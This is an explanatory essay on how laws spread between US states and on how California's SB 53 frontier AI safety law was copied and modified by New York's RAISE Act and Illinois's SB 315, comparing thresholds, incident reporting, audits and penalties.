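# How model laws and copied statutes spread between jurisdictions, and what this means for AI safety rules

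## What it means for a law to spread

Policy diffusion is the process by which some governments' policy choices influence the later choices of others. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in the United States, where fifty legislatures face similar problems and can read one another's statutes. Their cases include school attendance, state lotteries and smoking bans. Rules on artificial intelligence are a recent addition. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, and lawmakers in other states took up its text.

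A template is any text that a jurisdiction uses as the starting point for its own rule, whether or not anyone wrote it for that purpose. People have long asked whether shared templates in state law produce one coherent standard or only the weakest text that can pass, and the same question now applies to AI safety.

### Influence or coincidence

*Transnational diffusion*, a review, reports that scholars broadly agree that diffusion results from interdependence, meaning that what one government does affects what another does next. Two states' matching laws are not a case of diffusion if each state acted independently, whether because both faced the same problem or because the same party won in both.

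It can be hard to tell whether states copied a law from each other or adopted it independently for similar reasons. In 1913, eighteen states passed laws to support poor mothers so that their children could stay at home instead of going into institutions. Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, compared these states with the later adopters. In the last elections for governor before 1913, the Progressive party's average share of the vote was 15.2 percent in the eighteen states and 6.5 percent in the others. A White House conference in 1909 had also presented the idea to everyone at once. Some legislators may well have copied a neighbor's bill, but so many states could have acted in the same year without copying.

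Research on how laws spread took off with Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969). According to Baumgartner's 2006 essay of the same name, Walker got the idea while supervising student interns in Michigan's capital and noticing how often lawmakers asked agency officials whether other states offered a precedent. Walker then scored each of 48 states on how soon it adopted each of 88 programs after the first state did. Richer states tended to adopt programs earlier. Walker also looked for groups of neighboring states that adopted programs in a similar order.

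Gray's study of twelve laws on education, welfare and civil rights showed that a single score for each state hides differences between laws. South Dakota ranked last overall but was among the first ten states to pass one of the laws. New York and California tied for first, although each had failed to adopt one of the twelve. The same states led repeatedly only on civil rights. A state's general reputation as a leader is therefore weak evidence that it will lead on a new subject.

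Gray's other contribution was a simple model of how adoptions build up over time:

A(t+1) − A(t) = b × A(t) × (L − A(t))

Here A is the share of states that have the law in a given year, L is the largest share that could ever adopt it, and b is the chance that contact between an adopting state and a non-adopting one leads to a new adoption. Suppose every state could adopt (L = 1) and b is 0.3. A law in force in a tenth of the states then gains 2.7 percentage points the next year, a law in force in half of them gains 7.5 points, and a law in force in nine-tenths gains 2.7 points again. The share of states with the law therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

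The curve fitted all twelve laws closely, but a simpler model with no contact between states fitted nearly as well. Adding the contact term made a statistically significant difference for only six laws, none of them on civil rights. An S-curve would also appear if states simply became ready for a law at different times, most of them near the middle of the period, so the shape alone cannot show that any copying took place. Frontier AI laws have had only a handful of adoptions, too few to fit a curve yet.

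Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, tested both explanations together. For each year from 1964, when New Hampshire adopted the first lottery, to 1986, they estimated the chance that each state without a lottery would adopt one. Adoption was more likely in election years, in states with higher incomes and in states with fewer religious fundamentalists. With those conditions within the state held constant, each additional neighbor with a lottery still raised the chance of adoption. That result is much better evidence of influence than a map of adoptions, but it doesn't show what the influence was. Officials may have seen that a neighbor's lottery worked, or seen their own residents driving across the border to buy tickets.

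### Four mechanisms

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to distinguish learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion as ways that policies spread. They studied three kinds of antismoking rule in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and measures to keep cigarettes from minors. The mechanism matters because officials who learn from results elsewhere will tend to choose good policies, whereas officials who copy a prestigious city, or who fear losing business to the next town, may not.

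Learning means that officials look at how a policy has worked elsewhere and adopt it if it seems to have succeeded. Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn as the share of a state's population living in cities that already had the rule. When that share rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city would adopt the rule rose by 49 percent. This evidence is indirect, since nobody observed councils reading evaluations. Shipan and Volden defend the measure on the grounds that cities rarely repealed antismoking laws and that health research found the laws effective, but they concede that without such a record it would be harder to know what cities learn from one another. A law passed in 2025 has no such record, so the first states to copy it would have difficulty learning from it in this sense.

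Under economic competition, a government considers what it might lose to its neighbors, or gain from them, by adopting a law. A restaurant owner who must ban smoking may lose customers to a town ten miles away that has no ban. Shipan and Volden measured a city's exposure to this risk by comparing its population with that of nearby cities that lacked the rule. A small town beside an unregulated city five times its size is far more exposed than the city is. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a 33 percent fall in the odds of adoption. Competition can also encourage adoption when a jurisdiction benefits from having the same rule as its neighbors.

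Officials who imitate pay attention to who adopted a policy and little attention to what it did, because they want their city to resemble a leading one. Shipan and Volden tested for this by checking whether the nearest larger city in the same state had already adopted the policy. For Oakland, that city was San Francisco. When they tested imitation alone, a city was about three times as likely to adopt if the larger city had. When they tested all four mechanisms together, the odds were only about 1.6 times as high, mostly because some of what had looked like imitation was learning. The effect of imitation also faded within a couple of years, while the effects of learning and competition lasted. Population is a rough guide to whom officials admire, and state officials may imitate a peer instead of a larger state. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, describes officials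 who mimic a state because they see it as similar to their own in some relevant way, whether the policy succeeds or fails.

Coercion is pressure from a government with power over the adopter. Congress used it when it threatened to withhold highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In the antismoking study, the pressure discouraged adoption. A state law on smoking lowered the odds of a similar city law by 26 percent, and a state law that expressly barred local rules lowered them by 94 percent. Such a bar is a form of preemption, in which a higher level of government's law displaces a lower level's. In the debate over AI, the term means that federal law displaces state law. Preemption can also prompt a rush of local laws before it takes effect. When North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass smoking rules that would survive the state's bar, they passed 89, compared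 with 16 in all the years before.

Researchers use the same four categories for diffusion between countries, where coercion may come through trade sanctions or lenders' conditions. Political party is not one of the four, but in the American states it now seems to matter more than distance. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it. Since then, it has been whether states controlled by the same party had. The similarity of voters' opinions explains some of the general pattern but hardly any of the effect of party control. In the last two decades, states that moved from divided government to control by one party became more likely to pass laws that party favored, but no more likely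 to pass bipartisan ones.

DellaVigna and Kim stress that these patterns are descriptive. Party alignment could itself encourage learning or imitation, because legislators may trust evidence from allies or copy those they admire. Still, the recent record suggests that a template from California will spread first to states controlled by the same party.

### Where templates come from

A policy can spread as an idea, with each legislature writing its own law, or as a text that legislatures copy. These texts differ in who writes them and what backing they have.

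| Template | Who writes it | What presses others to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | The Uniform Law Commission, whose members come from every state | Commissioners urge their home legislatures to enact it with as little change as possible |
| Model law | Usually an association of regulators, lawyers or other professionals | Professional opinion, and sometimes a condition in federal law |
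| Model bulletin | An association of state insurance regulators | The expectations of fellow regulators |
| Interest group's draft | A trade association, company or advocacy group | Lobbying and friendly legislators |
| Another state's statute | That state's legislature, for its own use | Whatever advocates, companies and the first state's example supply |

A legislature may refuse any of these. The Uniform Law Commission, which the states support, cannot penalize a state that ignores or rewrites its acts. A model law leaves more room for local changes than a uniform act, but it can carry more force if another government makes it a standard. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, for instance, tied state rules on the outside review of refused health insurance claims to a model that insurance regulators had written. A model bulletin is standard guidance on how existing law applies. An insurance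 commissioner can issue it on the office's own authority, without a vote, so it is quick to adopt but limited to what existing law allows.

Unlike a model law, another state's statute was written to solve that state's own problem, and its drafters may not have expected other states to copy it. It appeals to busy lawmakers because it has already passed one legislature and lawyers have usually argued over its wording. But a state that copies the statute also copies the compromises made in the original state.

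A legislator can truthfully say that a bill follows another state's law even when a trade group wrote the text. In the 1930s states began to pass "fair trade" laws, which allowed a manufacturer to set the price at which shops resold its goods. California passed the first in 1931, and by 1941 all but four jurisdictions had something similar, according to *Trade Regulation-State Fair Trade Acts and Supplementary Federal Legislation* (1949). Walker notes that seventeen states copied the Arkansas version, word for word or with minor changes. Arkansas had in turn reproduced a model from the National Association of Retail Druggists, a trade group.

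### What happens to the text

Three things can happen when a template reaches a new jurisdiction.

Legislators may adopt a model law or another jurisdiction's statute nearly intact. They change agency names, dates and references to other statutes, but not the duties, the penalties or who must comply. The seventeen copies of the Arkansas law are examples.

A jurisdiction may instead adopt a law with substantive changes, which political scientists call reinvention. A later adopter might cover fewer companies, shorten a deadline, add an inspection or remove a penalty. Reinvention can strengthen a rule or weaken it, and one bill can do both in different clauses, so counting the changed words does not show whether the law became stronger or weaker overall.

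A jurisdiction may also not adopt the law. Its bill may die in committee or be vetoed by the governor, but much more often nobody introduces one. Researchers see this outcome least clearly because it often leaves no text. Baumgartner points out that Walker was as interested in innovations that did not spread, and in states proud to come last, as in the successes.

Much of the statistical work cannot distinguish laws copied intact from laws that were changed when adopted. The main data set behind DellaVigna and Kim's results records only whether a state adopted a policy and in what year, not the text of the law. That is enough for many policies but may not be for a safety rule, because two states can both count as adopters even if one has dropped the duty that mattered.

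### The AI rules in question

Most of the AI laws at issue apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A company needs to know before it builds a model whether the law will cover it, but capability is hard to measure in advance. Legislators have therefore relied on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train the model. It is counted in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

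A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in California's law. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to do this. Compute is a convenient proxy for a model's capability because developers can estimate it before training and check it afterwards, but it is imperfect because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less compute.

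Two duties recur in these laws. The first is to produce a safety framework, a document that explains how a developer assesses and reduces severe risks from its frontier models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A typical framework describes the tests the company runs, the results that would cause concern and the precautions it would then take. Several companies published frameworks before any state required one, so the legislators who first wrote the duty into law had company texts to work from. The second duty is incident reporting, which requires a developer to tell a public authority, within a set time, about specified harms or dangerous events involving a model. Neither duty by itself stops a company from releasing a model.

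States could write such rules first because they need no special grant of power to legislate for public safety, and their laws stand unless the Constitution or a valid federal law displaces them. Congress could impose these duties on frontier developers nationwide, but it has not. A bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and members have disagreed about whether a federal law should set safety duties or mainly stop the states from doing so. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required reports from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which was easy because no statute required the reports. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which left state legislatures free to continue.

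States often adopt a policy before the federal government does. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) covers 170 policies that began in the states, of which 81 later became national through an act of Congress, a court ruling or an executive order. The wealth, ideology and region of the early adopters did little to help predict which ones would. There was also no usual tipping point, since the number of states that acted before the federal government was spread almost evenly between one and nearly fifty across the 81 policies.

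## How California's frontier AI law was copied and changed

California's frontier AI law was the state's second attempt. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers legally responsible for keeping their largest models from causing disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it. New York and Illinois then enacted much of SB 53's wording, along with some clauses derived from the vetoed bill.

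### SB 1047

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It would also have covered costly fine-tuned versions, which are finished models adapted with further training. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and turning off every copy under the developer's control.

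Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The developer could not have released the model or put it to use if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. That ban would have let the state's attorney general argue in court that a company should not have released a model at all.

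Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed the audits as an amendment, starting in 2028, and the final text moved the start to 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations.

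In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the message and describes what followed. Newsom commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which stressed transparency and also favored outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. By July, legislators were moving from liability toward transparency, according to a comparison of bills in California, New York and Michigan by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank.

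### SB 53

California's Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). CSIS gives a start date that is a year too late. In his signing statement, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

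The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test and sorts developers by revenue instead. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A start-up that spent $1 billion on training before it had any revenue would not need a framework.

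SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, secures unreleased models and responds to incidents. The law lets the company choose its approach to each topic, but the company must "comply with" whatever it publishes. If it skips a test it committed to in the framework, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The company may change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

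SB 53 contains neither the shutdown duty nor the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. All that remains of the ban is a nonbinding legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The law also does little to address the objection in Newsom's veto message, since it still applies only to models above a high compute threshold. However, it requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

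According to CSIS, legislators added an outside audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The law still requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators and to disclose the extent to which those evaluators took part in assessing each new model.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislators had first used SB 1047 as a template, even though California's governor had vetoed it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, as introduced in March 2025, contained SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, its annual audit, its 72-hour deadline and a version of its protections for employees. The RAISE Act's list of reportable incidents, from the "inadvertent release" of a model to the failure of technical controls, repeated SB 1047's almost word for word.

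The legislature passed RAISE on June 12, 2025, three months before SB 53 reached its final form. By then the bill had lost its employee protections and its audit requirement, which CSIS reports had met fierce opposition. Even so, New York's bill was for a few months closer to SB 1047 than California's new law was. As passed, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) still barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those sums equal 10 and 30 percent of $100 million, the lowest training cost at which SB 1047 would have covered a new model.

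Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature would change it. New York governors often do this through a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill whose terms they settle with legislators before signing. The changes brought RAISE closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The amendment (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeals the whole article the legislature passed in June and replaces it with one built on SB 53. The new article has the same revenue test, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten topics for the framework, in the same order. It also copies some of California's legislative findings, including the one about due care that had replaced the ban.

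New York's copy changes some of California's rules. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. In California a large developer can set its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, but in New York an official must agree to any schedule other than every three months. That official works in a new office of the Department of Financial Services, and the office can write additional rules. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and to share the cost of running the office.

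New York left out SB 53's whistleblower chapter. It also cut its own maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the legislature had voted for in June. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Illinois

Illinois legislators could draw on both laws. Their SB 315 dates from January 2025, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, but its frontier AI text came much later. On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) that already contained California's definition of catastrophic risk. The bill passed 18 days later. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), or July 7, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

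Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes Illinois's law as modeled on those of California and New York, and the wording supports this. The definition of "deploy" matters because deploying a new model triggers the duty to publish a report on it. In California, a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to someone "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same phrase but adds research, so its exception is "for the primary purpose of researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model".

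Other parts of the Illinois law came from New York. Both states require a disclosure statement that names the same three levels of contact person and lists owners with stakes of 5 percent or more, although Illinois requires renewal every year and New York every two years. Both statutes penalize anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but neither defines that term, although both define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The two legislatures are unlikely to have made this mistake independently.

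Illinois also adopted most of SB 53's whistleblower protections. Employees who manage serious risks can report dangers to the state without retaliation, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists enhanced internal reporting among the law's distinctive features, but this distinguishes it only from New York's law, since California's has the same feature. California also lets employees who win in court recover legal fees and shifts part of the burden of proof to the company. Illinois left those rules out and relies on its existing whistleblower statute.

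SB 53 had already overridden local laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, though the law firm also counts the Illinois bar on local AI rules as distinctive. Illinois does seem to have added a small requirement that large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments in a format that software can read.

### The provisions compared

The table compares the main provisions across five texts. The labels in the columns for SB 53 and the June version of RAISE show changes from SB 1047. The labels in the last two columns show changes from SB 53.

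| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Copied the 10^26; dropped the cost test | Copied; new: some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Copied | Copied |
| Company threshold | None | New: framework duty only above $500 million in revenue | New: over $100 million spent on training compute | Copied | Copied |
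| Catastrophic risk | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Weakened: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage; new: loss of control | Weakened: 100 people or $1 billion | Copied | Copied |
| Published safety framework | Due before training; must meet a standard of reasonable care | Weakened: company chooses the content but must follow it | Weakened: due before deployment | Strengthened: must go into detail | Copied, but starts in 2028 |
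| Incident reporting | 72 hours | Weakened: 15 days; new: 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Copied | Strengthened: 72 hours; copied the 24-hour rule | Strengthened: 72 hours; copied the 24-hour rule |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, including some contractors and advisers | Weakened: mainly employees who manage serious risks | Dropped | Dropped | Weakened: fewer remedies in court |
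| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | Dropped | Dropped | Absent, as in SB 53 | New: from 2028 |
| Ban on deploying models that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped | Copied | Absent, as in SB 53 | Absent, as in SB 53 |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | Dropped | Dropped | Absent, as in SB 53 | Absent, as in SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Weakened: $1 million | Weakened: $10 million, then $30 million | Strengthened: $1 million, then $3 million | Strengthened: $1 million, then $3 million |

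Some of these labels are judgments. SB 1047 gave no number for "mass casualties", so a court might have set the threshold above or below SB 53's figure of 50 people. I marked the change as a weakening because the damage threshold doubled and the catch-all for comparable harms disappeared. The penalties are also hard to compare. SB 1047's were far larger but applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas under SB 53 a company can face a penalty just for failing to publish a required document.

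The reporting deadlines can mislead on their own. New York kept 72 hours throughout, but the amendment changed what a developer has to report. Suppose that thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody has yet come to harm. Under SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE, the developer would have had to report the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and New York and Illinois both copied that condition. The two later states therefore require faster reports than California, but of the same narrow set of events. (CSIS lists a 15-day deadline for Illinois. The statute sets 72 hours.)

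The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its requirement to publish a framework starts a year later, two years after California's. Most large developers will have to publish one for California in the meantime.

### How the audit survived in Illinois

From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the section of the Illinois act that covers frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. California and New York law impose no such duty, according to Latham & Watkins, but SB 1047 and the first draft of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar clause. All three texts require the auditor to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. Illinois also gives a newly covered company 90 days before the duty begins. The RAISE draft did the same, but SB 1047 did not, so the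 Illinois drafters probably worked from the RAISE draft or a closely related text, possibly the July 2025 version of SB 53.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The report must describe and explain any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

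The Illinois audit covers less than SB 1047's would have. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with a section that included the ban on unreasonable risk, and so would have had to consider whether the company's precautions were good enough. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework. An auditor could report that a company skipped a planned test for help with biological weapons, but the act sets no standard for judging whether the planned test was too easy. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general see the unredacted report on request, while Illinois officials can request only a redacted one. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have written binding rules for audits. Illinois auditors must instead follow generally accepted standards, which may take some time to develop for frontier AI.

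Concessions helped the duty pass the legislature. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, describes amendments that addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, the developer Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect a company's confidential information. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act.

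At least one large developer had also changed its position. OpenAI had opposed similar bills earlier but endorsed this one, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a report from a group that represents start-ups. It is hard to tell how much the concessions contributed to this change. By May 2026 California already required the largest developers to publish frameworks, and New York was about to, so most of what Illinois required would have added little to their burden. That may have made the audit easier to accept than in 2025, when it came with a whole set of new duties.

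### Bills in other states

Michigan's HB 4668, by Republican Representative Sarah Lightner, is closer to the earlier New York drafts than to SB 53. According to CSIS, it would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million on their models over the previous 12 months. The first draft of RAISE used the same two amounts, without the 12-month limit. The Michigan bill requires an outside audit and protects whistleblowers, but it lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. The bill was still far from final approval in June 2026.

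Massachusetts' S. 2630 is much closer to SB 53. CSIS's comparison shows the same compute and revenue thresholds, 50-person and $1 billion figures, and 15-day and 24-hour deadlines. The bill also protects whistleblowers and leaves outside evaluation optional. It, too, was at an early stage in June 2026.

In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish plans for protecting children and for preventing catastrophes. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which criticizes these laws, argues that states combine the two subjects partly to get around President Trump's executive order against state AI regulation. The White House opposed the Utah bill in February 2026, and the legislature adjourned in March without passing it.

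## The view that states are already building a common standard

By July 2026 three states had enacted frontier AI laws with the same compute threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk. Some analysts conclude that the states are building a national standard without Congress or a central drafting body.

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) made this case for the Carnegie Endowment in February, before Illinois had acted, in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*. They stress how much of SB 53's text New York copied, and call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful". They argue that states have not produced the many conflicting rules for frontier models that people who wanted Congress to override state AI laws had predicted. CSIS also saw signs of an emerging consensus in the laws and bills of five states.

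The view did well as a forecast. In June 2025 Singer suggested that California could lead a "harmonization effort", according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. The states' approaches differed widely at the time, and a month later Carnegie Endowment researchers still found the main questions unsettled. In October MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that New York's governor might use her power to negotiate amendments to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. She did, and the amendment became law in March 2026. Even observers who expected California to be influential had expected less. Two months before New York agreed to something close to wholesale adoption, *California's AI laws are setting national trend* (Maclachlan, 2025) quoted a lawyer who said that other states were borrowing California's principles but not adopting its laws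 wholesale.

### Why a second state would copy

The argument starts with which companies the laws cover. According to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. SB 53's revenue test also exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. The few companies subject to the full requirements offer the same models in every state. A frontier model is no more or less dangerous in New York than in California, so the states lack the kind of local reason for separate rules that a dry state has for writing its own water law.

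States also have a political reason to match each other's laws. MultiState expected New York to align partly because matching laws would help rebut the charge that states were creating a "patchwork", the usual argument for federal preemption. Phillips-Robins and Singer think SB 53's approach also looked less likely to provoke the industry. They write that Governor Hochul gave no public explanation for the change, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum she issued on signing the bill. She objected there that the legislature's version would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", an objection that California's existing text could meet.

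A common standard lets a company use one compliance program in several states. A developer has to determine only once whether its model is a frontier model and whether a given danger counts as a catastrophic risk. If New York had kept its June 2025 definition of critical harm, which began at 100 deaths or serious injuries, a developer would have had to assess the same model against two thresholds or apply the stricter one in both states. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the final laws of California and New York require identical safety frameworks and model reports. Both laws also allow state officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, so a future federal standard could replace some duties in both states without new legislation.

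Disclosure laws may be easier to copy than technical ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the conservative think tank AEI, favors mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that lets each company choose its own tests also gives legislators fewer technical details to disagree about.

Hochul agreed to align with SB 53 before that law had taken effect, so New York could not have learned from its results. Political safety, concern for the industry and the example of a leading state are better explanations for the copying. Copying for those reasons can produce matching laws just as well as learning can, but the match is then no evidence that the rule works. Mistakes can also become part of a common standard, as with the term "large frontier model", which New York and Illinois both use without defining.

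### The California effect

Legislators might choose the same text through imitation, but a second argument holds that a large market can set the rule for everyone, whatever other legislatures do. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). He argued that when governments compete for business, standards can rise as well as fall in the race to the bottom that people often fear. Car emissions were the leading example.

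California regulated car exhaust before the federal government did, because of its smog. When Congress began regulating exhaust in the 1960s, it barred other states from setting standards for new cars but let California keep stricter ones. In 1977 it allowed other states to adopt California's standards instead of the federal ones, and in 1990 it brought the federal standards closer to California's. Carmakers did not want to lose California's large market, and once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere. German manufacturers that sold many cars in California were more willing than some European rivals to accept strict standards at home.

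The effect occurs only if obeying the rule costs companies less than leaving the market. Companies must also either find it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere than to make a different product for each market, or expect to gain when rivals are held to a standard the companies already meet. The rule also has to apply to something that crosses borders, like a car; one state's minimum wage, for example, gives employers in other states no reason to raise pay.

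Frontier AI laws meet these conditions fairly well as long as they mainly require disclosure. Developers would find it hard to leave California, where Newsom often claims that 32 of the top 50 AI companies have their headquarters, according to Maclachlan. Requiring a safety framework adds little burden for a company that already had one, and publishing it online for Californians makes it available to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the second law, telling *The New York Times* that similar legislation in two large states was good for the policy environment, according to the Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). Both had reportedly lobbied against the RAISE Act before Hochul signed it.

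However, the California effect undermines the claim that a second state gains little by differing. If national companies follow the strictest rule everywhere, any large state can raise the standard for the whole country with one stricter clause. New York's shorter deadline for incident reports may do this. The effect also makes plain copying less useful, because New Yorkers could already read the frameworks that California required. By copying, New York gained its own confidential reports and its own power to punish violations, but the value of both depends on how its officials use them.

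The car example also gives less reason to expect states to keep their laws the same on their own, because Congress required uniformity for cars. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a state that follows California must adopt standards identical to California's, and it may not make manufacturers build a "third vehicle" that differs from both the federal and the California versions. No federal statute requires states that copy an AI law to keep it identical.

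### The same words under different officials

Critics of the convergence view can accept that the texts match and still doubt that the rules are the same, because officials decide what a text requires in practice, and their powers differ among these states.

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. In New York, they go to the new Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Illinois legislators amended their bill to meet concerns from the state's emergency management agency, so their approach may be closer to California's. An emergency agency is used to asking whether the public is in danger now, while a financial regulator is used to examining a company's internal controls over many years and may ask for more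 documents when a report arrives.

A larger difference is who can write regulations. California's Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the law each year (McGuireWoods, 2025). An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law leaves such changes to the legislature. New York's AI oversight office can add transparency requirements by regulation. In September 2026, Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Illinois legislature relied on generally accepted auditing standards for its audits, so auditors will supply much of the detail. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier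 AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes the shared definitions but calls other parts of New York's law "a marked departure" from California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer, who called the differences minor, also knew about New York's rulemaking power, but its importance will depend on how the state uses it.

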